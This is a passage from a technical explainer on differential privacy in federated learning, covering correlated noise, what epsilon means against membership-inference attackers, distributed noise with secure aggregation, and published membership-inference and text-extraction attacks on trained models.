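However, each update now appears in several nodes, so each node needs more noise. With 1,024 rounds and clients that each take part once, every update appears in 11 nodes, and the noise in each node must be √11 times as large to keep ρ the same. A running total never needs more than 10 nodes, so its noise is at most √110, or about 10.5, times that of a single ordinary round. With independent noise in each round, it would reach 32 times that of a single round.

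The privacy accounting is easy to get wrong. Kairouz and colleagues corrected their published paper because one proof overlooked that a user who takes part repeatedly can contribute to several leaf nodes and more than once to a node above them. After the correction, for training with many passes over the data, DP-FTRL began to outperform DP-SGD with amplification at a higher ε than they had first reported.

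Matrix factorisation generalises the tree. A matrix A turns the list of updates into running totals, and a designer can factor it as A = BH. The server multiplies the updates by H, adds independent noise, and multiplies the result by B. The last step correlates the noise across rounds, and it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee because it is post-processing. The tree is one possible factorisation, and an optimised one can give more accurate totals at the same level of privacy.

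*Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (2023) proves that correlated noise does better than independent noise for some learning problems. The monograph *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) reports that industry uses such methods at a global scale. According to *DP-λCGD* (2026), designers still can't reliably tell in advance which split will produce the best model, because the error measures they minimise predict the model's performance imperfectly. That paper's method needs hardly more memory than training with independent noise.

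### What ε means for an attacker

Whatever method an attacker uses for membership inference on a client, there is some set of models for which the answer will be "yes". The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability of a model in that set if the client did take part, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the same probability if it didn't. Putting this set into the definition of differential privacy gives

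TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Swapping the two datasets gives a similar limit on how often the attacker can correctly say "no". *Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) derives both limits. Conversely, *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) shows that a procedure is differentially private if it meets these limits for every possible test.

An attacker who wants to accuse people with confidence needs a low false positive rate. The middle column below shows the highest possible true positive rate when the false positive rate is 0.1%. The last column uses a bound from *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) to show how confident an attacker who starts at 50% could become that the client took part. Both columns leave out δ.

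| ε | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Highest certainty, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88% |
| 4.6 | 9.9% | 99% |
| 10 | No limit | 99.995% |

At an FPR of 0.1%, the main bound on the TPR has no effect once ε exceeds about 6.9, because it is then above 100%. At ε = 10 it is about 2,200%. The bound from swapping the datasets still applies, but it only keeps the TPR below about 99.995%.

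How confident an attacker can become also depends on its initial estimate. If ε is 1, an insurer that thinks there is a 1% chance that a customer's records were in a cancer study can raise that estimate to at most 2.7%.

These are upper limits for the best possible attacker, who may know everyone else's data, and real attacks may achieve far less. A high ε therefore guarantees little, but it isn't evidence that an attack will succeed. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) notes that if a test reliably exceeds the inequality's limit, it establishes a lower bound on the real privacy loss, which can prove a claimed ε wrong.

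### Whose data the guarantee covers

The two datasets in the definition differ by one unit of privacy, which can be a single record or everything one client contributes. McMahan and colleagues chose the client as the unit because a person may type the same sensitive phrase many times, so hiding one instance would achieve little.

A record-level guarantee extends to groups of records but weakens quickly as the group grows. An (ε, δ) guarantee for one record becomes a (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ) guarantee for k records, by a general result in Vadhan's tutorial. If ε is 1 and δ is 10⁻⁶, a patient with ten records has ε = 10 and δ = 0.22, which is almost no protection. McMahan and colleagues considered converting record-level protection into user-level protection this way and judged it impractical.

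Client-level guarantees weaken for groups of clients in the same way. Under zCDP, ρ grows with the square of the group's size. In the earlier example with z = 5, ten phones that each take part once have a joint ρ of 2 and an ε of 12.5. If those phones belong to the members of a group chat, the guarantee protects each member's contribution well, but it gives much weaker protection to a secret that appears on all ten phones.

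Some papers define neighbouring datasets by adding or removing one unit, and others by replacing one unit with another. Switching between these conventions can change ε by a factor of up to two, so a smaller published ε doesn't always mean a stronger guarantee.

Even with the right unit and a small ε, differential privacy doesn't hide facts about the population. Dwork (2011) illustrates this with Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would have risen whether or not her data was in the study, so the harm comes from the finding rather than her participation. The finding may also help her by persuading her to quit. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, take the view that the study hasn't leaked her information, even though her insurer now knows more about her than before.

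Differential privacy limits what others learn from Mary's own data, but not what they would have learned without it. Some people will find this a narrow idea of privacy, but no useful study could guarantee that nobody learns anything new about Mary, since the purpose of the study is to learn about smokers.

### Why the result must be random

A deterministic training procedure, which always produces the same model from the same data, has no meaningful differential privacy guarantee if adding one client changes the model. Suppose the model changes from A to B. The probability of getting B is then 1 with the client and 0 without it. For the set S = {B}, the definition requires 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, so δ must be at least 1, which is a condition every training procedure satisfies.

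A deterministic procedure can be differentially private with a useful δ only if it produces the same model from every dataset. The model must stay the same whenever one client joins or leaves, and adding and removing clients one at a time can turn any dataset into any other.

Ordinary federated averaging picks cohorts at random, but this randomness alone isn't enough for a meaningful differential privacy guarantee. If the exact sum for a cohort with a certain client could never arise without that client, δ must be at least the client's chance of being selected at least once, which approaches 1 over many rounds. The random masks in secure aggregation don't help either, because they cancel before the server gets the sum.

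### Other standards for output privacy

This argument shows that differential privacy needs randomness, but not that it is the only sensible standard. An older standard, k-anonymity, requires every row of a published table to share its identifying details, such as age range and partial postcode, with at least k − 1 other rows. A deterministic procedure can achieve that, but the protection can fail when two tables overlap. In an example from Fioretto and colleagues, Marcia appears in two tables that are each 4-anonymous. Only one combination of postcode, age range and credit score occurs in both, so anyone who knows she is in both learns that her score is 613.

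Another option is to limit the difference between the two probabilities in the definition instead of their ratio. The largest such difference is called the total variation distance. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) sets the noise by limiting this distance. With a limit of 0.10, an attacker with an FPR of 0.1% could still have a TPR of 10.1%, so the paper adds a second measure that lowers the maximum TPR to 0.92% in its experiments. Vadhan objects to limiting the difference alone because a limit small enough to rule out publishing random people's records also rules out useful results.

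Researchers have also measured privacy by mutual information, which is how much an output reveals about the data on average, as in *Hypothesis Testing under Mutual Information Privacy Constraints in the High Privacy Regime* (2017). The average can stay low even if a rare output exposes someone completely, so limiting it gives each individual a weaker guarantee. Bun and Steinke proved that zCDP also limits mutual information. If n people's records are independent of each other, the output of a ρ-zCDP procedure contains at most ρn nats (about 1.44ρn bits) of information about them.

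## Where the noise can come from

Differential privacy requires randomness in the result, but any source will do if it provides enough. In federated learning, either the server or the clients can add noise. It might even be possible to add no noise, if the clients' updates are unpredictable enough to hide one another.

### Relying on the other clients' updates

When one client's update is summed with others, the others act as noise around it, because the server normally doesn't know them. This noise doesn't reduce accuracy, because training needs those updates anyway.

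Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, calculated how well this works on average. They used mutual information, which here is the average amount that the sum reveals about one client's update. They assumed that all clients' data comes from the same distribution and that each client takes a single gradient step per round, on a random batch of B examples. If the gradients also meet some technical conditions, the information in a sum of N updates is at most

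(d\*/2) · ln(N/(N − 1)) + K·d\*/((N − 1)B)

Here d\* is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary, which can't exceed the number of parameters. K is a constant that depends on how the gradients are distributed. The logarithm is exact for gradients that follow a bell curve, and the other term allows for gradients that don't. With ten times as many clients, the bound falls to about a tenth.

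In an experiment with a small image classifier, Elkordy and colleagues estimated that a sum over 20 clients revealed less than 5% of the information in one client's batch of photos. The leakage grew with the number of rounds.

A batch of photos contains a lot of information, so a small percentage of it can still be many bits. For 90 clients and a model whose gradients vary in 7,850 directions, the bound's logarithmic term alone is 44 nats, or 63 bits. A single bit is enough to answer whether a record was in the training data. The sum may reveal far less than the bound allows, but the bound doesn't rule out membership inference.

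An average can also hide a client who is completely exposed. Elkordy and colleagues gave an example with four clients, in which the last quarter of the entries is zero in three of the updates but not in the fourth. That part of the sum therefore comes entirely from the fourth client. This could happen in the simple text model described earlier if only one client in the cohort has typed a particular word.

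### Telling two updates apart

*Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) studies the worst case instead. In its test, the server knows that a client sent one of two updates, x or x′, and tries to use the exact sum to work out which one.

The sum of many independent updates is roughly Gaussian, so the other clients' updates act as Gaussian noise. How well the server can tell x from x′ then depends only on Δ, the distance between them in standard deviations of that noise, adjusted for correlations between entries. If the server picks the likelier candidate, it is wrong 31% of the time when Δ is 1 and 2.3% of the time when Δ is 4.

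For a model with d parameters and n other clients, Ngo and colleagues showed that the worst pair of updates has

Δ ≥ 2√(d/n)

The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose no update is longer than r√d, so that its entries have a typical size of at most r. Two updates that point in opposite directions can then be 2r√d apart.
2. Each of the n other clients contributes a variance of at most r²d, added up over all d directions. Together they contribute at most nr²d.
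3. The average direction therefore has a variance of at most nr², so in at least one direction the noise has a standard deviation of no more than r√n.
4. If x and x′ lie at opposite ends of that direction, they are at least 2r√d / (r√n) = 2√(d/n) standard deviations apart.

Ngo and colleagues used a model with 7,850 parameters for EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With 90 clients, n is 89 and Δ is at least 18.8. At that distance, the server would make about 3 errors in 10²¹ guesses. By comparison, with the noise multiplier of 5 from the previous section, one client's participation moves the sum by only 0.2 standard deviations, and someone trying to detect it would be wrong 46% of the time.

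Bringing the lower limit on Δ down to 1 requires four times as many clients as parameters, or 31,400 clients per round for this small model and four million for a model with a million parameters. Splitting the model into pieces and summing each separately doesn't help, because the privacy losses of the pieces add up.

The formula assumes that the clients' updates are independent. This favours secure aggregation, since related updates would reveal more. The formula also assumes that the sum of the updates behaves like Gaussian noise. Ngo and colleagues proved this for a model of fixed size as the number of clients grows, but here the parameters far outnumber the clients. In their numerical checks on artificial data, the approximation was also accurate for larger models. Real training may never produce the worst pair.

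They therefore used updates from actual training to run a privacy audit, an attack that puts a lower bound on the real ε. They selected 60, 70 or 90 of 100 clients for a single round. The server could simulate the training, so it generated 25,000 sample updates to estimate how the sum of the other clients' updates was likely to vary. For ADULT, a dataset of census records, it then searched 5,000 possible updates for the pair that would be easiest to tell apart.

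Ngo and colleagues repeated the test 5,000 times for each initial model, using ten initial models for ADULT and five for EMNIST. On ADULT, the false positive and false negative rates could both be as low as 0.005 at once, and both were lower on EMNIST. Going from 60 to 90 clients made little difference. Even at ε = 7, δ was above 0.1, which is too high for a useful guarantee. The true ε could be much higher, because 5,000 trials are too few to demonstrate an ε above about 7.2, however well the attack works.

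The ADULT model has only 210 parameters, so the formula gives a minimum Δ of 3.1 to 3.8, or error rates of 3% to 6%. The attack did much better, probably because the entries of real updates are correlated, which leaves some directions with very little noise.

Despite its title, the paper describes an attack on one round of training rather than on a finished model. The server chooses two candidate updates that are easy to tell apart, and it sees the exact sum from that round. It doesn't have to find out whether a particular record was in anyone's data. The audit is good evidence that secure aggregation gives no worst-case guarantee for a client's update, but it doesn't measure how much the public could learn from the trained model.

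### Differential privacy without added noise

Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*, worked out when an exact sum could be differentially private. Their unit of privacy is one record, and the randomness comes from the client's choice of which records to train on in each round.

In this setting, the sum of the updates is a weighted combination of the gradients of individual records. Suppose a client replaces one record with another whose gradient is not a combination of the existing ones. Whenever the client includes the new record in a batch, the sum takes a value that was impossible before. So δ must be at least the probability of picking that record. For a batch of 64 out of 1,000 records, that probability is 6.4%, whereas a useful δ would be around one in a million.

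Even if the new gradient is a combination of the others, ordinary batches don't provide enough randomness. A client can choose only a finite number of batches, so only finitely many sums are possible, and a new record can easily produce a sum that wasn't possible without it.

Zhang and colleagues therefore analyzed a different way of training, in which every round uses every record, each with a random weight drawn from a normal distribution. If these weights randomize each client's update in every direction in which the model can change, the sum of the updates is differentially private. ε is lower when there are more clients or when there is more randomness in the direction that has the least. The phrase "without noise addition" is a slight overstatement here, because ordinary training doesn't include these random weights.

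A client with 600 records can produce randomness in at most 600 directions, which leaves at least 7,250 directions of a 7,850-parameter model without any. The guarantee can still hold if all gradients, including that of any replacement record, stay within the directions the randomness covers. Gradients of large networks tend to concentrate in a few directions. But someone would have to inspect every client's gradients to confirm that they stay within the covered directions, and secure aggregation is designed to prevent that inspection.

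Zhang and colleagues conclude that these conditions will rarely hold in practice and that clients still need to add noise. They propose that each client measure the natural randomness of its own gradients and add noise only in directions that have too little. This could reduce the total noise, though each client would have to compute a separate gradient for every record it holds.

### Noise from the server or from every client

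When engineers add noise deliberately, they can choose its distribution and calculate ε in advance, but they still have to decide who adds it. In central differential privacy, as *DisAgg* (2026) defines it, the server sums the updates and then adds noise to the total. In local differential privacy, each client adds enough noise to protect its own update before sending it.

Suppose 10,000 clients each clip their update to length 1, and the privacy target requires noise with a standard deviation of 5. A central server adds that noise once, to the sum, while under local differential privacy every client adds it to its own update. The 10,000 draws partly cancel, but their total still has a standard deviation of √10,000 × 5 = 500, which is 100 times that of the central noise.

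The randomised response survey from the previous section is a form of local differential privacy. With 10,000 respondents, its estimate of how many people have the sensitive trait has a standard error of about 87 people. A trusted researcher could instead collect honest answers, count the people with the trait and add noise to that count. At the same ε of 1.1, the noisy count would have a standard error of about 1.3 people. With a million respondents, the survey's standard error rises to about 870 people, while the researcher's stays at about 1.3.

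Local noise would probably have ruined the language model that McMahan and colleagues trained on Reddit posts. If each of the 5,000 users had added full noise, with a clipping limit of 15, the average would have contained noise of 15/√5,000, or about 0.21 per parameter. In their experiments, noise of 0.2 was enough to destroy the model's accuracy.

*SoK* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026) reviews methods that combine cryptography with differential privacy. It describes a Google system that collected usage statistics with local noise and failed to detect a signal common to a million users, despite billions of reports.

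Local noise protects clients without requiring them to trust anyone else. With central noise, they have to trust the server to add it and not to misuse what it sees beforehand, even if secure aggregation limits the server's view to the exact sum. One remedy is to add the noise inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the server's hardware that its operator can't read.

### Noise in shares

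Distributed differential privacy achieves the accuracy of central noise without a trusted server. Each of n clients adds noise with a standard deviation of σ/√n to its update, and secure aggregation then sums the noisy updates. The variances of independent noise add, so the total variance is n × σ²/n = σ². In the example, each client adds noise with a standard deviation of 5/100 = 0.05.

| Method | Noise each client adds | Noise in the sum | Noise in the average | What the server sees |
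|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | None | 5 | 0.0005 | The exact sum, or every update if there is no secure aggregation |
| Local | 5 | 500 | 0.05 | Noisy updates, each private on its own |
| Distributed | 0.05 | 5 | 0.0005 | Only the noisy sum |

A noise share of 0.05 hides almost nothing in an update of length 1, so this method fails if the server can see individual updates. Its guarantee against the server therefore depends on the same cryptographic assumptions as secure aggregation. Capano and colleagues call this guarantee computational differential privacy because it holds only against attackers with limited computing power.

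Someone who breaks the key agreement years later can read each stored update with only its tiny share of noise. Under local differential privacy, each update would still have its full noise. The published model is computed from noisy sums, so someone who has only the model, and not the stored updates, faces the full noise whatever their computing power.

### Fitting noise into secure aggregation

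Secure aggregation works with whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, but Gaussian noise is continuous. Clients could draw Gaussian noise and round the result, but the usual privacy proof would no longer apply, because each client would round before the values are summed. Computers also can't represent continuous noise exactly, and the resulting errors can break the privacy guarantee.

Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, designed a procedure that uses whole numbers before the sum. For the 10,000 clients in the example and a model with a million parameters, it could work like this:

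1. The client clips its update to length 1.
2. It rotates the update, using random signs that everyone knows and a fixed matrix. The length stays the same but spreads evenly over the entries, so each is about 0.001 in size. Without this step, a few large entries could wrap round.
3. It divides every entry by a grid spacing, here 0.0005, and rounds the result randomly to one of the two nearest whole numbers. For example, 42.3 becomes 43 with a probability of 30% and 42 otherwise, which is right on average.
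4. It adds whole-number noise to every entry. A share of 0.05 is 100 grid steps.
5. It wraps the result at the limit and sends it through secure aggregation.

The server receives the wrapped sum, interprets numbers in the upper half of the range as negative, and reverses the scaling and the rotation.

The grid has to be fine because rounding can make an update longer, and a longer update needs more noise to hide it. At a spacing of 0.05, the clipped update would be 20 grid steps long, but rounding a million entries could stretch it to about 500. At 0.0005, it is 2,000 steps long and rounding adds only about 3%. In Kairouz and colleagues' procedure, a client rounds the original update again if the rounded version exceeds a set length.

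A finer grid produces larger numbers, which need more bits. The wrap-around limit has to be large enough for the total as well as for each client's number. In this example, about 17 bits per parameter would usually be enough even if all the updates pointed the same way.

If the range is too small, the noisy total may wrap. If numbers wrap round at 100, as in the earlier example, the server interprets a noisy total of 53 as −47. This error makes the model less accurate but doesn't weaken its privacy, because wrapping the noisy total is a form of post-processing.

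Kairouz and colleagues proved that, with enough bits, the mean squared error is within a constant factor of the error with central noise. In their experiments on estimating averages, 16 bits per entry nearly matched central Gaussian noise.

### Discrete Gaussian and Skellam noise

The whole-number noise in step 4 comes from a discrete Gaussian distribution, where the probability of the number k is proportional to e^(−k²/2σ²). A single draw gives the same privacy guarantee as ordinary Gaussian noise. But the sum of several discrete Gaussians isn't a discrete Gaussian, so Kairouz and colleagues had to prove that it is close to one.

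The sum of the clients' noise is distributed extremely close to a discrete Gaussian if each client's share is large enough. When two draws each have a variance of 3, the probability of any total differs from the discrete Gaussian value by less than one part in a trillion. For 10,000 clients that each add noise with σ = 1 and can each change the sum by at most 1, ρ is provably below 0.0002, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.1 for δ = 10⁻⁶.

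The method fails with smaller shares. At σ = 0.05, a discrete Gaussian draw is practically always zero, so even 10,000 draws would add no noise. The grid therefore has to be fine enough for each share to span at least about one step. Capano and colleagues report that at σ = 0.5 with 10,000 clients, the proven bound on the privacy loss is already a million times the bound for Skellam noise, an alternative.

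Agarwal, Kairouz and Liu (2021), in *The Skellam Mechanism for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, proposed Skellam noise as an alternative. A Skellam number is the difference between two independent Poisson counts. A Poisson count is a random number that can describe, for instance, how many calls arrive at a switchboard in an hour. The sum of independent Skellam numbers is also a Skellam number, and its variance is the sum of their variances.

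Clients can safely add Skellam noise in small shares because the shares sum to exactly the right distribution. For example, to give the sum a variance of 25 on a grid with steps of 1, each of 10,000 clients adds Skellam noise with a variance of 0.0025. For any one parameter, about 9,975 clients then add zero and roughly 25 add 1 or −1.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that the privacy loss of Skellam noise with total variance μ is at most about 1 + c/μ times that of Gaussian noise, where c is a constant. The difference is negligible for the large variances that a fine grid produces. Skellam noise gave about the same accuracy as Gaussian noise in federated training on handwritten characters, Shakespeare's plays and questions from the programming site Stack Overflow.

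At realistic settings, noise built from Poisson samples performed about as well as discrete Gaussian noise, so the choice between them is partly practical. Standard software can already draw Poisson samples, but engineers might have to write their own discrete Gaussian sampler, and a mistake in it could break the privacy guarantee. Discrete Gaussian sampling can also be up to 40% slower, according to Capano and colleagues.

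Some cryptography already contains noise that could provide differential privacy. Methods based on learning with errors, the family of problems behind Willow, hide a message with small random errors that decryption normally removes. Capano and colleagues describe a design that draws the errors from a discrete Gaussian distribution and leaves them in the sum, so clients don't need to add other noise.

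### Dropouts and colluding clients

When a client drops out, the sum loses both its update and its share of the noise. If 30% of the clients in the example drop out, the variance of the noise falls by 30%, but each remaining client can still change the sum by as much as before. For one round with δ = 10⁻⁶, ε therefore rises from 1.07 to 1.29.

Colluding clients weaken the guarantee in the same way, because they know their own noise and can subtract it from the total. A client that secretly adds no noise has the same effect, and the server can't check because it never sees individual updates. In Kairouz and colleagues' theorem, n is therefore the number of trustworthy clients, not the size of the cohort.

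To withstand t colluders and s dropouts, each of n clients can add noise with a variance of σ²/(n − t − s) instead of σ²/n. If 10,000 clients prepare for 1,000 colluders and 3,000 dropouts, each uses a variance of σ²/6,000. If nobody drops out, the standard deviation of the noise in the sum is 29% higher than the required σ.

That is a modest amount of extra noise, but it rises steeply with the number of colluders. If all the clients but one may collude, the last one has to add the full noise. Nobody knows in advance which client that will be, so every client has to add the full noise, and the sum becomes as noisy as under local differential privacy. In tests with 100 clients per round, Capano and colleagues found that preparing for 99 colluders cut the accuracy of image classifiers by up to 70 percentage points.

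A server that can register fake clients defeats this protection, just as it defeats secure aggregation alone. If 9,999 of the 10,000 clients are fake, only the real client's own noise of 0.05 hides its update, which can have a length of up to 1.

If all clients generate the same noise from a shared secret seed, it doesn't matter who drops out, but any single curious client can remove the noise because every client knows all of it.

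*Dordis* (2022) handles dropouts by having each client add more than its normal share of noise. Once the server knows how many clients have dropped out, it removes the excess, leaving the total at the required level. More clients may drop out during the removal, so each client splits its noise into parts that suit different numbers of dropouts.

### Noise that no participant can remove

Several recent designs don't rely on clients to add the noise. In *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025), three servers hold the sum in secret shares and each adds discrete Gaussian noise to it. Each server's noise has half the required variance, so the total variance is one and a half times what is needed. If one server subtracts its own noise, exactly the required amount remains. Client dropouts don't reduce the noise, and its standard deviation is only 22% higher than with central noise.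 However, two servers working together can remove two thirds of the variance, leaving half the required amount.

Another design that Capano and colleagues review adds a server that generates the noise and encrypts it for the servers that compute the sum. Only the extra server has the unencrypted noise, and it never has access to the noisy sum, which the other servers can read. The total noise is no higher than with central differential privacy, and training takes about 10% longer. The design fails if the extra server colludes with one that can read the noisy sum.

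The servers can also generate the noise jointly using a cryptographic protocol, so that none of them knows it. This needs neither extra noise nor a specially trusted server, but it is slow. For a network with about 90,000 parameters, Capano and colleagues measured 3.11 seconds per training step with jointly generated Gaussian noise and 0.25 seconds when each participant drew its own share.

Whole-number noise is slower still. Programs that generate it usually repeat a step until a condition is met, and the number of repetitions can reveal the noise. To prevent this, the joint version has to run a fixed number of repetitions, large enough for nearly every case. In one test over a slow network, discrete Gaussian noise took 233 seconds and ordinary Gaussian noise took 19 seconds. Skellam noise, the easiest for clients to draw on their own, took about 20 minutes even on a fast local network.

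An approach with less overhead is to give each client a short list of encrypted noise values made by other clients, from which it picks one without being able to read it. Colluders then don't know which clients picked which of their values. So far, the designs that do this add noise only once, to the finished model, because repeating the protocol in every round would add a lot of overhead. This limits them to simple models, since it is hard to calculate how far one person's data might have moved a neural network's final parameters.

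In *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026), each client adds noise to its gradients locally, then splits the noisy result into secret shares for several servers. Even if all the servers collude, they see only noisy gradients. The paper reports much higher accuracy than with local differential privacy alone. Splitting a number into shares doesn't change the total, so secret sharing alone can't explain the gain. There must be some other difference, such as less noise per client, but less noise would also give the gradients less protection if the servers colluded.

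## Experiments that attack the finished model

Secure aggregation gives the server the same sum, apart from rounding, as adding up the updates in the clear. The finished model is therefore practically the same, and an attack that needs only that model works equally well with or without secure aggregation. Most of the experiments below used models trained on pooled data, but the same attacks apply to federated models.

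### Why models leak

Training reduces a model's loss on the training examples, so the model usually fits them better than examples it has never seen. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers that labelled every training image correctly but only 60% to 90% of new images.

Part of this gap comes from memorisation. Neural networks can learn even randomly labelled data, which contains no pattern that would help with new examples. A line of work that Vitaly Feldman began in 2020 argues that the most accurate models may have to memorise some of their training data. Suppose a hospital's training data contains a single X-ray of a rare bone disease. With only one example, there is no way to tell whether the image is typical of the disease or mislabelled. The model will probably recognise the disease in the next patient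 only if it memorises the image. Many datasets contain a large number of such rare cases, so ignoring them all would make the model noticeably less accurate. As a result, the people with the most unusual records tend to be the most exposed.

### Guessing membership from the loss

In 2017, Shokri and colleagues pioneered membership inference against machine learning models. As Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, the attacker collects data similar to the target's training data and trains "shadow models" on it. The attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, so they can compare its predictions on those records with its predictions on others. They then train a separate model to recognise the difference and apply it to the target's predictions.

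A simpler attack, which Yeom and colleagues described in 2018, calculates the target model's loss on a record and labels the record a member if the loss is below a threshold. Carlini and colleagues tried this on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories. When half the photos were members, the attack was right 60% of the time. Among the 1% of photos with the lowest loss, which the attack rates most likely to be members, only 48% were members. The attack was right about all of the 1% with the highest loss, so it could reliably identify only photos that were not in the training data.

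The loss attack fails to identify members because a clear photo of a ship has a low loss whether or not the model was trained on it. A useful attack has to distinguish training photos from photos that are just easy to classify.

An attack's average accuracy can hide serious privacy violations that affect only a few users. Carlini and colleagues compare two attacks that are each right 50.05% of the time on average. The first identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the second is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Only the first seriously violates anyone's privacy. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend measuring an attack's true positive rate (TPR) at a very low false positive rate (FPR), such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

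The FPR matters even more when few of the people checked are members. Suppose an insurer checks 100,000 customers, 100 of whom were in a cancer study. With a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 10%, the attack flags 50 members and 9,990 others, so only about 0.5% of the customers it flags were in the study. With a TPR of only 2.2% and an FPR of 0.001%, it flags about two members and one other person.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

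Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) takes into account how easy each record is. To test whether a photo was in the training data, the attacker does the following:

1. Train many shadow models, half of them with the photo in their training data and half without it.
2. Record how confident each shadow model is in the photo's correct label. Convert each confidence p to log(p/(1 − p)), because the converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
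3. Fit one bell curve to the values from models trained with the photo and another to the values from models trained without it.
4. Query the target model and divide the height of the first curve at the target's value by the height of the second. A high ratio suggests that the photo was in the training data.

For example, suppose the target model is 98.2% confident about two photos, which converts to a value of 4, and that shadow model values have a standard deviation of 1 in every case. For the first photo, which is easy, shadow models average 5 if they trained on it and 4 if they didn't. The ratio is 0.6, which is weak evidence against membership. For the second photo, which is unusual, the averages are 4 and −1. The ratio is about 270,000, which is very strong evidence of membership. A loss threshold would treat the two photos identically.

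The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that no test has a higher TPR at a given FPR than one based on the likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates this test, because it reduces the whole model to a single number and assumes that number is normally distributed. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that the attack may be suboptimal if the losses follow some other distribution.

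Carlini and colleagues used LiRA with 256 shadow models to attack models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar photos in 100 categories) and a small language model trained for 20 passes over Wikipedia sentences. The table compares LiRA with their own versions of the two earlier attacks.

| Attack | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, Wikipedia | Overall accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
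|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 59.4% |
| Original shadow-model attack | 0.3% | 1.6% | Not tested | 59.6% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 1.4% | 63.8% |

LiRA's overall accuracy is only slightly higher than that of earlier membership inference attacks, but it confidently identifies far more members of the training set. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, it found 2.2% of members on CIFAR-10 and 11.2% on CIFAR-100.

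A model that performs well on new data isn't necessarily safer. The CIFAR-10 models had a much smaller gap between training and test accuracy than models trained on ImageNet, a larger photo collection, but were easier to attack at low false positive rates.

LiRA requires the attacker to have the record, its correct label and enough similar data to train shadow models. Another client in the same federated project may well have such data. Training took only about six minutes per CIFAR model in these experiments. An attacker can also train all the shadow models in advance, without the records to be tested. Doing so lowered the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% by at most 20%.

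LiRA is still the standard baseline. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) calls it the state of the art when the attacker can train enough shadow models. The attack in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) needs less computation. It compares the record with many other records and can work with only one or two extra models.

### Strong attacks on language models

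Training hundreds of shadow models takes a lot of compute when the target is a large language model, so for years researchers used weaker attacks, which often did little better than guessing. It was unclear whether language models leaked little or the attacks were poor. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). In most experiments, they ran LiRA with 128 shadow models.

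The main metric reported is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. For models of different sizes, each trained once on every text in a dataset of the usual size for that model, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model.

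Repeated training on the same text increased leakage. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its dataset, and 0.744 after two passes over half as much data. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. However, at the lowest false positive rates, the TPR sometimes fell with further passes.

Dataset size had a less regular effect. In single-pass training of the 140-million-parameter model, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and was below 0.7 with much smaller or much larger datasets. With the dataset fixed at 8.3 million texts, larger models leaked more.

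This is good evidence that typical large-scale training leaks little about the average text. But an AUC can't show that everyone is safe. As Carlini and colleagues point out, an attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty would have an AUC barely above 0.5. Hayes and colleagues found that longer texts and texts used late in training were often easier to identify. They also found that many guesses about individual texts would change if the training data were shuffled differently.

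Some earlier studies reported an AUC of around 0.8 on existing language models with attacks that needed much less compute. They used texts published after the model's training cutoff as non-members. Hayes and colleagues point out that this undermines the results, because an attack could succeed just by telling newer text from older text.

The weak attack results for language models are more reassuring for phones than for hospitals. A keyboard model trained on millions of phones, most of which take part once, is closer to the single-pass experiments. A hospital project in which every client joins every round is closer to the ten-pass experiment and usually has far less data.

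### Extracting text

A language model can also reveal its training data by writing it out. Researchers usually call a passage extractable if some prompt makes the model produce it. In early attacks, researchers gave a model the beginning of a training example and had it fill in the rest, such as a credit card number. A later attack on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, didn't require knowing how any training example began. The attackers generated many samples and checked them against the training data.

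An attacker who succeeds at membership inference can't necessarily extract the text. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members, of which 713 really were. They prompted the model with the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of each and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the most exposed member, an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

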